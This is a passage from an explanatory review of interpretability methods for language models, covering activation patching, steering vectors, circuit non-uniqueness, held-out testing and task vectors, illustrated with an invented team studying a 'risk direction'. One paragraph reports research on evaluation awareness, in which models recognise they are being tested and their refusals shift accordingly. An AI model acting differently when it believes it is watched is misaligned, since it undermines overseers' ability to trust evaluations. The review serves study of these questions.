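An intervention can push activations outside their natural range. In the two-number example, no prompt produces (0, −1), so the model's response to that state does not show how it handles real prompts. Tanyel and Ayvaz cite work by Grant and colleagues (2026) showing that such unnatural states can activate hidden pathways. The invented team could record how far activations extend along the risk direction on ordinary prompts. If they range from −2 to 2, an effect that appears only after adding 10 is weak evidence of how the model makes ordinary choices. This check is only partial, because each number can be within its usual range even if the combination never occurs.

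Other components can compensate after an ablation. Suppose one attention head adds 3 to the margin, and a second head that normally adds nothing starts adding 2.5 once the first is gone. The ablation then lowers the margin by only 0.5, so the team would greatly underestimate the first head's effect. GPT-2 has such backup heads on the "Mary and John" task. The team can measure the first head's own contribution by freezing the later components at their original values during the ablation. Compensation also weakens the whole-activation check, because a swap might have no effect only because other components compensated.

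A direction can also overlap with another direction that causes the behaviour. If v = 0.8a + 0.6r, where a stands for the named concept and r, at right angles to a, stands for something else, then adding 5v also adds 3 units of r. It may be that r alone causes the behaviour.

Research on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, has run into this problem. Steering models along directions for evaluation awareness also changed their refusals of harmful requests. This suggested that models refuse more because they recognise the test, but Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*, point out that the steering directions could have overlapped with directions that control refusal. They suppressed neurons linked to models writing that they are being tested, and refusals fell. When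 they repeated this but protected the part of the neurons' output that lies along the refusal direction, many of the refusals came back, while the models still rarely mentioned a test. Much of the fall in refusals had therefore come from the overlap with the refusal direction.

The hypothetical team can run a similar check. It can subtract from the risk direction any component along the direction for a known rival explanation, such as a tendency to answer "A", and steer again with what remains. This removes only the rivals that the team has thought of and found directions for.

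### Counting the explanations that pass

Even if an intervention avoids all these problems, a different explanation might have passed the same tests. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* measured how often this happens, using networks small enough to list the candidate explanations. The main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are many ways to build XOR from simpler logic gates. One checks that at least one input is true but not both. Another checks whether the first is true without the second, or the second without the first.

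The researchers searched in two ways. In the first, they listed every circuit in the network, ran each one alone, and kept those that always gave the right answer. For each surviving circuit, they then listed, layer by layer, every logic gate consistent with each neuron's activations. In the second, they started with a proposed algorithm, tried every assignment of its variables to groups of neurons, and kept the assignments with perfect interchange intervention accuracy.

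The first search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 explanations in total. In the second search, the researchers tested only two algorithms. Both passed, and together they fitted the network in 159 ways.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. No network had exactly one explanation in the first search, and fewer than 2% did in the second. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the decrease levelled off after four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

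These counts overstate the conflict in one respect, because the study treats two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons. A network can hold copies of a variable in several places, so both explanations could be correct. The result for algorithms is harder to dismiss, because two different accounts of how the network computes XOR both got perfect scores. Looking for the simplest explanation did not single one out either.

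The study does not show how many explanations fit a large language model, because nobody can list all the candidates. Fewer explanations may fit a model that has to perform thousands of tasks with the same neurons than a network with one task. But researchers who assume that their explanation is unique would need to show why only one fits a large model.

### How much freedom should the map have?

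Distributed alignment search uses a rotation to map between activations and an algorithm's variables. Researchers could allow more complicated maps, since a model might not store its variables along straight directions. But Sutter and colleagues (2025) argue that an unrestricted map can align almost any algorithm with almost any network.

The invented team can see why from an extreme case. Suppose the model actually chooses the option with the shorter description, which happens to be the safer one on all 100 of the team's prompts. The team proposes an algorithm with the variable "which option is riskier". It then builds a map that labels each prompt's activation with the prompt's number, from 1 to 100, and with which option is riskier.

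To run a swap, the team keeps the number from the base prompt, say 7, and takes the second label from a source prompt where the other option is riskier. No real prompt has this pair of labels, so the team can assign the pair to any unused activation. It picks one that makes the model give the answer the algorithm predicts. If it does this for every such pair, the algorithm gets a perfect score on all the swaps because of how the team chose the map, even though the model never computed risk. This works as long as the model's ordinary answers match the algorithm's, each prompt has a distinct activation, and enough activations produce each answer.

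Limiting the map to rotations rules out this trick, but it assumes that the model stores the variable in a separate linear subspace. If a model represented risk by the length of a vector and something else by its direction, no rotation would separate the two, and the search would miss a variable that the model uses. A failed search is therefore evidence only against a linear representation of the variable.

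Rotations can also be too flexible. Tanyel and Ayvaz quote Sutter and colleagues' remark that a linear map can "sometimes achieve IIA higher than the DNN's accuracy", where IIA is interchange intervention accuracy and the DNN is the network. In such cases the map itself may have learned part of the task. Testing the map on tasks it was not fitted to partly addresses this, since the team's table of 100 prompts has no entry for a new prompt.

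### Do different circuits do different things?

Two studies from 2026 examined non-uniqueness in real language models and came to different conclusions about how much it matters.

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asked whether two competent analysts would find the same circuit. The question matters legally because the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work. Mahale searched for circuits behind the "Mary and John" task in GPT-2 Small and varied seven choices, including the ablation method, the measure of success and the prompt wording. Every option came from published code, and Mahale fixed the analysis plan before the main run.

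Of 15,840 combinations of choices, 7,561 produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their edges (connections between components). A fixed rule turned each circuit into a short statement about where in the model the behaviour is located and how many components it involves. The two statements differed for 73.2% of pairs. The most common statement placed the behaviour in early layers, and the next most common placed it in late layers.

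The measure of success was the most influential choice, but standardising it still left 59.4% of pairs in disagreement. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, and only on whether they pointed to early, middle or late layers, 27.1% of pairs disagreed. Random circuits of the same sizes disagreed in 38.2% of pairs, so the searches did find something about the model.

The circuits also behaved differently, agreeing barely more often than expected by chance (Cohen's kappa of 0.015, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Mahale concludes that the searches did not find one mechanism in different forms.

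Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found almost the opposite. They used a copying task, in which a model that has seen "A B C D" and later "A B C" should continue with "D". They kept the task and search method fixed and varied only how common the tokens were in the models' training data. They tested five models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters under five conditions, consisting of four bands of token frequency and a mixed control. They ran three searches for each combination of model and condition, which produced 75 circuits.

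The circuits for rare and common tokens had different edges, and those for rare tokens were larger. But the edges found for one frequency band also improved performance on the others, and activations could be exchanged between bands. In every model except the smallest, the edges shared by most bands were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches within a single band also gave different circuits, so much of the variation came from the search. A researcher who compared only the edges might therefore mistake their differences for evidence that the models copy rare words by a separate mechanism.

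As a positive control, the researchers trained small transformers to copy from the prompt when given one cue and to answer from memory when given another. In six of these models, ablations confirmed that the two rules used different components, and the same tests detected the difference. On the copying task, the tests could still have missed an advantage of about one or two percentage points of accuracy, or a difference in the token positions or features the circuits used.

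The two results are compatible, because the studies varied different things. Bayat Makou and colleagues drew repeated samples using one method and one standard of success, and found the samples interchangeable. Mahale changed the method and the standard, so Mahale may have been searching for different objects. About a third of Mahale's circuits had only 10 of the model's 32,491 edges. Circuits that small may be fragments of a mechanism, and two fragments of the same mechanism can behave differently. The low agreement is therefore better evidence that the methods select different things than that GPT-2 has many separate mechanisms for the task. Both studies were also narrow. Mahale tested one model on one task, and Bayat Makou and colleagues tested mainly copying, with a smaller replication on subject-verb agreement.

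A circuit can also succeed because the evaluation keeps edges that are not part of the explanation. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran each circuit with only the edges that the search had selected. Keeping every outgoing edge of any component in the circuit, which is a more common practice, raised apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points.

A team that finds two different circuits should test each one on the other's prompts, keeping only that circuit's edges, before concluding that they are equivalent or that there are two mechanisms. Repeating the search and keeping the edges that appear in most runs gives a more stable result than any single run.

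### Many steering vectors with the same effect

Steering vectors raise a simpler version of the same problem. If later layers use only the second of two numbers, adding (0, 1) has the same effect on the output as adding (5, 1). In general, if later layers ignore some vector u, then v and v + u steer the model identically. *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) uses this argument to show that behaviour cannot identify one steering vector as the correct one without further assumptions.

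Their proof assumes that the output changes in proportion to the added vector, and it needs directions that have no effect at all on later layers. Such directions may be rare in the residual stream, since Makelov and colleagues found none after layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. More plausibly, many directions have very small effects.

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested whether different vectors can have the same effect on a model's output, using vectors for formality, politeness and humour in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. They mixed each vector with a random one at right angles to it, kept the vector's length about the same, and compared the texts produced with the original and mixed vectors on 100 new prompts. The differences were negligible. However, they scored the texts mainly by counting marker words and measuring sentence length, so they could have missed subtler differences. The result therefore supports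 only rough equivalence for these three traits.

Which of the equivalent vectors the team uses may not matter if it only wants to steer the model, but it matters a great deal if the team also wants to monitor the model by reading how far activations extend along the vector. On the activation (1, 0), the vector (0, 1) gives a reading of 0 and (5, 1) gives 5, although both steer the model in the same way. A vector that steers the model successfully may therefore still be a poor measure of the concept.

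Venkatesh and Kurapath list several additional assumptions that can narrow the choice, including that the true vector has few non-zero entries, that the underlying traits vary independently, and that the signal stays the same across settings while accidental correlations change. The last is the easiest to build into an experiment, because the team can choose settings in which risk is no longer correlated with answer position, wording or tone.

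### "A cause" and "the mechanism"

These problems don't undermine the weakest causal claim, which is that adding the risk direction changes the choices on the prompts the invented team tested. A patch that works through a dormant pathway still changes the output, and so does adding a vector that overlaps with another.

The team needs more evidence to claim that activations at this site are a cause of the model's ordinary choices. Swapping the whole activation between prompts that differ in risk should change the choice in the same direction as the learned patch, and the patched activations should resemble natural ones. Finding a second circuit does not refute this claim, because an effect can have several causes.

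The team would also have to rule out rival explanations before calling its finding "the mechanism". Passing the usual tests is not enough, since two algorithms had perfect scores in the XOR network. When several circuits pass and each works on the others' prompts, the team can describe what they have in common. For example, it can say that these edges are enough to produce the behaviour under a stated form of ablation, without claiming that the model has no other way to produce it.

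## How is an intervention tested on tasks it was not built from?

The hypothetical team computed its risk direction from gambles over small sums of money. If the direction represents risk, adding it should also change the model's choices between medical treatments, but it should not if the direction represents something particular to the team's prompts, such as the idea of a coin flip. The team can distinguish these possibilities with a held-out intervention, in which it settles every detail of the intervention on one set of tasks and then applies it unchanged to others.

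### What to fix and what to vary

Before the test, the team should write down the layer, the token position, the direction v, the strength, the outcome measure and the pass mark. Some of these need a rule instead of a fixed number. Position 37 may fall on an unrelated token in a longer prompt, so the team might specify "the last token of the second option". Mueller and colleagues allow such rules in their benchmark because the position of the right answer's token depends on the length of the question. Strength also needs a rule, because adding 5v may be a large push in a task where activations hardly vary along v and a small one where they vary a lot. The team can set the strength at, say, twice the standard deviation along v on ordinary prompts from the new task, which it can measure without looking at the effect of steering.

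The outcome measure might be the share of safer choices. The intervention might pass if it raises that share by at least 15 percentage points, and by at least 10 points more than a random direction of the same length does.

The test is more severe the more the new prompts differ from those used to build the intervention. The table is ordered roughly from mild tests to severe ones.

| What is new | Example for the risk direction | What a pass counts against |
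|---|---|---|
| Items | The same sentences with other sums | The direction fits particular numbers |
| Wording | "A one in two chance" for "a coin flip" | The direction depends on particular words |
| Topic | Medical treatments | The direction carries something about money |
| Task | Naming the most it would pay for insurance | The direction prepares an answer such as "A" |
| Context | The same choice late in a long conversation | The effect depends on what surrounds the choice |
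| Model | The same procedure on another model | The result is a quirk of one model |

The order is only a guide, because a change of wording can be harder than a change of topic. One of Nadaf's function vectors worked perfectly in most wordings of a task and mostly failed in another. The team can also combine rows, and target a particular rival explanation by changing the answer labels or the persona. In the last row, the direction can't stay fixed, because two models don't share an activation space. The team has to repeat the same procedure for finding a direction in the second model, or learn a map from one model's activations to the other's.

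Many papers call a test "held-out" when only the items are new. Such a test is legitimate, but it doesn't support a claim about the model's choices in general.

### How leakage creates an effect

Leakage means that information from the test items has influenced the intervention. It most often happens when researchers choose the layer or the strength by looking at test results.

Suppose that steering at any layer changes 20 of the model's 100 answers but has no real effect on caution, so each change is equally likely to go towards the safer option or away from it. At any one layer, the net change averages zero, with a standard deviation of √20, or about 4.5 points. If the team tries 32 layers and reports the best result, it should expect a rise of about 9 points. If it tries four strengths at each layer, it should expect the best of the 128 results to be a rise of about 11 points. In both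 cases, the expected effect of the winning setting on new items is zero.

Testing each layer for significance does not solve the problem, because each additional test raises the chance that some layer passes by chance, as repeated revisions of a behavioural test do. With a 5% false-positive rate, that probability would reach 81% for 32 layers if their results were independent. Neighbouring layers usually give similar results, so the inflation is smaller in practice but does not disappear.

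To prevent leakage, the team divides the data into three sets. It computes the direction on the first, chooses the layer and strength on the second, and runs the chosen setting once on the third. The sets must differ in whatever is supposed to be new. If the same five sentences appear in all three with different sums, the team has tested only new items. Leakage can also come from decisions made after the run, such as dropping a task on which the direction failed, or switching from the share of safer choices to the margin because the margin moved.

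### Benchmarks that build this in

RAVEL, a benchmark that Huang and colleagues published in 2024, tests whether an intervention can change one attribute of an entity without changing the others. Mueller and colleagues use the part about cities, which covers country, continent and language. Suppose a researcher claims to have found where a model stores a city's continent. If that part of the activation is copied from a sentence about Tokyo into the prompt "Paris is on the continent of", the model should answer "Asia". If the same swap is made in a prompt about the language of Paris, the model should still answer "French".

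Half of the test prompts ask about the attribute the researcher is changing, and half ask about another. Doing nothing therefore scores about 50%, because it is right whenever the answer should stay the same, and so does swapping the city's whole activation, which is right whenever the answer should change. In Gemma-2 2B, swapping the whole activation scored between 46% and 49% on the three attributes, averaged over layers. Distributed alignment search, which learns which subspace to swap and is trained to pass this kind of test, scored 75% for continent, 63% for language and only 57% for country.

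The invented team could use this design. Half of its new prompts would offer two options that differ in risk, and half would offer options that are equally risky but differ in another way, such as how soon they pay. Intervening on the risk direction should change the model's choices only in the first half.

*MIB* divides its data into training, validation, public test and private test sets. Researchers upload their proposed location and their method for extracting the variable, and the benchmark scores these on data the researchers have never seen. Its causal-variable track compares ways of dividing an activation into parts, and distributed alignment search did best overall. In one task, the model picks the letter of the right answer from four options, and the proposed variable is the position of that answer in the list. Averaged over layers in Gemma, the model's output matched the prediction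 in 79% of swaps with distributed alignment search, 56% when selecting among the activation's own numbers, 48% with features from a sparse autoencoder (a network trained to rewrite activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary), and 43% when swapping the whole activation. In the circuit track, methods that use gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection generally did best.

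Mueller and colleagues also report each method's result at its best layer, which was 96% for distributed alignment search on the answer's position, but the average is safer to rely on.

Each track has a public leaderboard, which opened in 2025 with the benchmark's own baselines as the first entries. The held-out data are mostly new items within a known task, so a high score is good evidence against overfitting to the training prompts, but it does not show whether a variable found in multiple-choice questions also works in another kind of task.

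### How reliably steering works on new inputs and models

Even on new questions from the same dataset, steering often fails or has the opposite effect. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested Llama 2-7B-Chat, a model from 2023, on 36 datasets of two-option questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. For each dataset, Braun ran the model on 250 questions, once with the answer that shows the behaviour and once with the answer that does not, and averaged the differences between the two activations. Braun then added this average vector to the model's activations while it answered 500 other questions.

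On average, steering raised the score of the intended answer, but it lowered that score on about a third of the individual questions. In single datasets, that share ranged from 3% to 50%, and a push in a random direction would give 50%. The average effect can be positive despite these failures. For example, if steering raises the score by 2 on 65 questions and lowers it by 1 on another 35, the mean effect is +0.95.

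Braun found two properties of the training activations that predict how well a dataset can be steered. One is agreement, meaning how closely the difference for each question points in the same direction as the average difference. The other is separation along the steering direction:

d′ = |mean₊ − mean₋| / √(½(var₊ + var₋))

Here mean₊ and var₊ are the mean and variance of the readings for answers that show the behaviour, and mean₋ and var₋ are those for answers that do not. If the groups average 1 and −1 and each has a standard deviation of 0.5, d′ is 4 and they barely overlap. With a standard deviation of 2, d′ is 1 and they overlap heavily. Datasets with higher agreement and higher d′ had larger effects and fewer reversals. The invented team can compute both measures before steering, but Braun's correlations come from one model and one way of making vectors.

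According to Braun's thesis, Tan and colleagues (2024) found that some behaviours could not be steered and that steering vectors transferred poorly when the prompts changed.

Results also vary across models. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested function vectors and two other steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The original studies had used only a few models. In the larger test, many models showed no improvement and some got worse. Success in one model is therefore weak evidence that the same procedure will work in another.

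### A test on rules the model already handles

New tasks can also show that an intervention that seems perfect does the wrong thing. Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, started from a failure in Llama-3.2-1B. When asked whether one statement follows from another or contradicts it, the model nearly always answered that it follows. It was nearly always right about rules such as "Alice is a friend of Bob, so Bob is a friend of Alice", and always wrong about violations such as "Alice is married to Bob, so Alice is married to Alice".

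Yuan and Vlachos computed a vector from the difference between successful and failed cases and added it in layer 13 of 16. When they applied it only to the rules the model got wrong, accuracy on those rules rose from 0% to 100%, with no side effects. However, the correct answer to every one of those items is "contradiction", so any intervention that makes the model output "contradiction" would score 100%, whether or not it fixed the model's handling of those rules.

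They therefore applied the same vector to 500 items from the rules the model already handled. A vector that repaired the reasoning should not change those answers, but accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, and the model wrongly labelled 298 items as contradictions. Two other results also suggest that the vector did not repair the reasoning. On three other benchmarks, adding a constant to the score of the wanted label gave the same accuracy as steering. Adding the vector only at the final label reproduced the full effect, while adding it only during the written reasoning before the label had no effect.

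The study also reports accuracies at odds with its conclusion that no strength restores the contradictions without damaging the other answers. Its table of strengths gives perfect accuracy on the original benchmark at 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and a fall to 68% only at 1.5, the strength used in the test. If the table is right, a weaker push would have corrected every contradiction and kept every other answer, and the drop to 40.4% shows the effect of pushing too hard. Even that would not prove that the push repaired the model's reasoning. A constant push can sort both kinds of item perfectly only if the model's margin already separated them, so the fault would be a badly placed cutoff, like the one Villuri and colleagues found. The vector's sign is also puzzling, because the formula gives a vector pointing towards the successful cases, where the statement does follow, yet adding it produced contradictions.

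The design is useful whichever explanation is correct. Yuan and Vlachos propose counting the intervention as a general repair if accuracy on the familiar rules stays at 95% or above. This criterion is too lenient, because a vector with no effect would also keep accuracy high. The team needs to show both that the intervention changes the model's behaviour where the concept should matter and that it has no effect where the concept should not.

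### Predictions committed in advance

In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar (2026) guarded against leakage by committing their predictions and pass marks to a public code repository before measuring anything on the held-out data. They studied sign errors in mathematics. In one case, Qwen-2.5-72B computed every product correctly but wrote a minus instead of a plus, and answered 323 instead of 83.

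The researchers used five models and two tasks, determinants of 4×4 matrices and integration by parts. They chose the layers and the pass marks on a discovery set of 1,000 cases and ran the test on 2,253 new cases. Both sets include correct solutions as well as errors. They replayed each model's own written solution up to the sign in question and measured the lead, which is the score of the sign the model had written minus the score of the other sign.

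They took the direction d from the model's output weights, subtracting the weights for "+" from those for "−", adjusting for the model's final scaling step and setting the length to one. At two late layers of each model, they then changed the layer's output h:

h_new = h − α(h·d)d

At α = 1 this is ordinary ablation. The main test uses α = 3, which leaves −2 times the original component along d, so an output that leaned towards minus now leans twice as far towards plus, and vice versa.

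The researchers made six predictions for each model. The first three were that the sign is decided late in the network, that the chosen layers push towards the sign the model writes, and that the direction separates minus from plus. The next two were that removing the direction moves the errors and that the signal also moves correct answers in a stated way. The sixth was that steering flips errors, meaning that it changes the sign of the lead, while a random direction of equal size does nothing. For Phi-4, the smallest model, the researchers predicted that the interventions would fail.

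| Model | Pass mark for steering | Held-out result | Predictions confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | At least 5% flip | 18 of 66 (27%) | 1 of 5 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | At least 20% (determinants) and 40% (integration) flip | 46 of 80 (58%) on determinants | 5 of 6 |
| Phi-4-14B | At most 10% flip | 6 of 145 (4%) | 6 of 6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Lead falls steadily with strength (exploratory) | 71 of 163 (44%) | 6 of 6 |
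| Qwen-2.5-72B | Lead falls steadily with strength | 6 of 25 (24%) | 5 of 6 |

Of 29 predictions, 23 passed. Gemma had five predictions because the researchers withdrew one pass mark before measuring. It failed four of them, all narrowly. For example, removing the chosen layers together lowered the lead by an average of 1.235, and the pass mark was 1.5. Qwen's failure was clearer, since the direction separated minus from plus, but one layer later than the layers named in advance. Mistral failed the prediction about how late the sign is decided in integration, with 55.7% of cases against a pass mark of 60%.

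The total needs some care to interpret. Phi also missed its 95% mark for lateness in integration, scoring 92.2%, but counts as a pass because its document scored the two tasks together. Predictions with the same number can refer to different experiments in different models, and some marks were easy to reach. Readers can still check all this in the record, which is rare.

The steering effect was specific to the chosen direction. Across all five models, steering along the random direction flipped 1 of 923 wrong minus signs. But the chosen direction does not represent whether a sign is wrong. In Llama, steering along it also turned 131 of 138 correct minus signs in determinants into plus signs and changed none of 72 correct plus signs. In Mistral, it made some correct plus and minus signs wrong.

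The title refers to Phi. Agarwal and colleagues measure localization as the share of errors in which the lead peaks in the last quarter of the network. Phi had the highest share on determinants, at 97%, and reached 100% on integration. Yet only about 4% of its wrongly written minus signs flipped on either task, compared with up to 93% elsewhere. (The 93% is 13 of 14 cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 69% to 99%.)

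This contrast depends heavily on whether the outcome measure is the drop in the wrong answer's lead or the share of answers that flip. On determinants, the edit lowered the lead of Phi's wrong minus signs by 8.8 on average, more than in any other model. Phi's answers stayed the same, though, because their lead was so large to begin with (median 17.8). In Llama, the edit lowered the lead by only 4.5 but flipped 35% of the wrong signs.

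The evidence that Phi's sign is well localized is also weak. Removing the five chosen layers together lowered Phi's lead on determinants by 0.19, while removing five random layers lowered it by 2.70 on average. So the study shows that where a lead peaks does not predict whether steering will flip the answer, but not that this holds for a site that has also passed an ablation test.

Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the type of mechanism predicts the result better. In their account, the edit works more easily on layers that always push towards minus than on layers that amplify whichever sign the model already favours. But Llama, their clearest example of an amplifier, is among the easiest models to steer.

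The Gemma experiments show how leakage can enter even a careful study. The committed document named layers 55 and 58, but the main steering experiment used layers 58 and 60. The study says in one place that layers 58 and 60 were fixed on discovery data, and in another that they were identified from held-out data. The result given for the one prediction that held for Gemma is the same 18 flips as in the main experiment, so it may not come from the committed layers either.

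Finally, the new cases are new problems of the same two kinds. The direction worked on both tasks, but this is much weaker evidence of generality than the transfer of a risk direction from money to medicine would be. The direction comes from the output weights for two symbols, so it should work to some extent wherever the model is about to write one of them.

### What a failed transfer means

Suppose the risk direction makes the model more cautious about money but has no effect on its choices between medical treatments. Researchers could disagree about why. The model may represent financial and medical risk separately. It may have a general representation of risk that the team estimated badly. Or it may not use information about risk at all when it compares treatments, and instead choose the one that appeared most often in its training data.

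To check the last possibility, the team needs a behavioural test on the new task. It can vary the chance of a bad outcome while holding everything else about two treatments constant. If the model's choices do not change with that chance, the failed transfer is not evidence for or against the direction. The team should also measure the margin by which the model prefers one treatment, because if it is wide, the direction might shift the preference a long way without changing the answer, as the edit did in Phi.

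To check whether the direction was badly estimated, the team can split its original examples in half and compute a direction from each half. Cosine similarity measures how closely the two directions agree, and is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. If they have a similarity of r and differ only by random noise, the direction computed from all the examples has a similarity of about √(2r/(1 + r)) to the one that unlimited examples would give. This is 0.97 for r = 0.9, which is a good estimate, but 0.68 for r = 0.3, in which case the team needs more examples.

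Braun found that for most of the 36 datasets, directions computed from 150 examples had a similarity above 0.95 with the direction computed from 500. The 500 included the 150, which raises the similarity somewhat. For datasets that were hard to steer, the direction needed more examples to stabilise.

A stable direction can still be the wrong one. Braun also made vectors for each behaviour from seven styles of prompt. These vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, and largely on the same datasets. Braun concludes that vectors fail because of how the model represents the behaviour, which a single straight direction may approximate poorly. Better prompts alone therefore seem less likely to fix a failed vector, though all seven styles used the same questions.

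The most informative further test is to compute a second direction from the medical choices by the same procedure and try it on new items from both tasks.

| Effect of the medical direction | Most likely reading |
|---|---|
| Changes medical and financial choices | A shared representation exists, and the first direction captured it badly |
| Changes medical choices only | The model uses separate representations, or each direction carries something specific to its task |
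| Changes neither | The method or the layer is wrong for this task, or no single direction carries medical risk |

In the last case, the team can swap the whole activation between two medical prompts that differ only in risk. If that changes the model's choice, information about risk passes through this layer in a form that one direction does not capture. If the choice stays the same, the team should look at other layers and positions.

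A representation can be specific to one task. Agarwal and colleagues found that when Gemma made errors on determinants, layer 58 tended to push towards minus, whichever sign the model wrote. When Gemma made errors on integration, the same layer supported the sign the model wrote. In Llama, the layer that pushed most strongly towards minus also differed between the tasks.

If the medical direction works on both tasks, the team can build a better one from several topics. With five topics, the team would compute the direction from four, test it on the fifth, and repeat until each topic had been left out once.

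## Is the signal the concept, or the task and answer in hand?

Suppose the invented team uses five topics, leaving out one at a time when it builds its risk direction, and the direction works on each topic left out. This shows that the direction does not depend on a particular topic, such as money or medicine. But every prompt asks the model to compare two options and answer "A" or "B", so the direction could encode that task, or the answer the model is about to give. This task-state explanation should be taken seriously because language models do carry such signals.

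### Task vectors and function vectors

When a prompt contains worked examples, such as "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", a model can often infer the task and continue with "dirty". This is called in-context learning, and it does not change the model's weights. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, found that one activation can replace the examples. They ran a model on a prompt with examples and saved its activation at the last arrow. They then ran it on a prompt with only a new word and an arrow, and overwrote the activation at that arrow with the saved one, which they called a task vector.

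In Pythia 12B, the task vector raised accuracy at naming the last item in a list from 9% to 98%, compared with 100% when the model was given examples. Accuracy at naming a person's language rose from 1% to 72%, compared with 76% with examples. For the previous letter of the alphabet, it rose only from 0% to 24%, compared with 42% with examples. As *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) points out, the vector comes from a different prompt, so it contains no information about the new input. It must therefore supply the task, leaving the model to work out the answer.

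Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced similar information to a few attention heads. They took prompts with examples and shuffled the answers, so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on correct prompts and measured the change in the probability of the right answer:

effect of head = P(right answer, head replaced) − P(right answer, shuffled prompt alone)

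If the probability rises from 0.05 to 0.12, the head's effect is 0.07. They averaged this effect over many prompts and tasks and kept the few heads with the largest values. The function vector for a task is the sum of those heads' average outputs on it. Adding it to the residual stream can make the model perform the task without examples. (Nadaf's function vectors came from a simpler subtraction of average activations.)

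Researchers have not settled what these vectors contain. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a weighted combination of the examples in the prompt, which would make it less abstract than a representation of the task itself.

### How a contrast picks up more than the concept

Subtracting one group's average activation from another's keeps everything that differs between the groups on average. Suppose that preparing to answer "A" adds a vector a to the activation, and preparing to answer "B" subtracts it. The model picks the safer option, which is "A" in 80% of the prompts where the options differ in risk. The average for those prompts includes 0.8a − 0.2a = 0.6a. In the comparison prompts, the model answers "A" and "B" equally often, so the average includes none of a. Subtracting the second average from the first gives a risk direction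 that contains 0.6a as well as whatever represents risk.

Listing the safer option first in exactly half of the prompts would remove this term, but not a difference in task. The model can compare payoffs alone when two options are equally risky, but it may have to weigh payoffs against odds when the risks differ. The direction could then represent that weighing, even if the answers are balanced.

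A direction can also encode the prompt's format. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) extracted function vectors for seven relations, such as opposites, plurals and causes, from three formats: free-answer prompts in English, free-answer prompts in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice prompts in English. Vectors for the same relation were nearly at right angles across formats, whereas a vector that encoded only "opposite" should be similar in all three. In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors from the same type of format had an average cosine similarity of 0.90.

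They also ranked the attention heads of four models by causal effect on the answer and, separately, by consistency. Consistency measures how much more alike a head's outputs are for prompts with the same relation than for prompts with different relations, whatever the format. In every model, the two top-five lists shared no heads, and the top-20 lists shared between zero and four. The two properties are still somewhat related. In Llama 3.1 8B, the top-100 lists shared 28 heads, while two random lists of 100 from the model's 1,024 heads would share about ten.

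Opiełka and colleagues then made "concept vectors" by adding up the outputs of the most consistent heads, and compared them with function vectors on prompts that mixed English opposites with French translations. After "salty", Llama 70B normally began the French word for it. A function vector for opposites taken from English prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The function vector from French prompts made the first syllables of French opposites more likely, and the one from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points. Concept vectors raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 to 54 points, whichever prompt format they came from.

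That example is a single query, and on average the concept vectors had smaller effects than function vectors from the matching format. They also did almost nothing when the prompt had no examples of the relation, so they seem to strengthen a relation that is already active in the model. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that the consistent heads may detect the relation for other heads to carry out, or may be a backup that ordinary runs don't need. They looked for heads that encode all seven relations, so they may have missed heads that encode only one. Still, ranking components by their effect on the answer is likely to turn up some that are tied to the format, and these may not be the ones that encode the concept most consistently.

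### Does steering put the model in a state it would use?

A vector might still work by recreating the state the model enters when it performs the task naturally. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested this in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, starting with a case where they knew what a real state should do.

Suppose an edit changes a model's internal record of a light from off to on. If the model computes from that record, it should conclude that the light is off after "press the switch" and on after "wait". If the edit only made the word "on" more likely, the model would answer "on" both times.

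Shih and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to follow a sequence of moves and write the current state after each. One part of the state depended on the order of the moves. The researchers changed that part in the activations, left the written text alone, and checked the next state the model wrote. The model applied the next move to the edited state in 80% of cases under one set of rules and 91% under another, compared with about 2% for edits in random directions. When they changed the upcoming move, the next state changed to match. Versions that had not learned to write out intermediate states stayed at chance.

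They then tested ordinary function vectors on past tenses in Qwen2.5-7B and on translation into Spanish in Llama-3.1-8B. Each test began with a prompt whose examples had shuffled answers. As a reference, they replaced the last token's activations, from the chosen layer onwards, with those from the prompt with correct answers. The table gives the rise in the margin for the right answer as a share of the rise from this replacement.

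| Change to the shuffled prompt | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector at its usual strength | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Correct prompt's activation, at one layer only | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| Function vector, shrunk to the size of the natural change | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Natural change, enlarged to the function vector's size | 0.61 | −0.10 |
| Another task's function vector, equally large | 0.67 | −0.03 |
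| Random direction, equally large | 0.18 | −0.32 |

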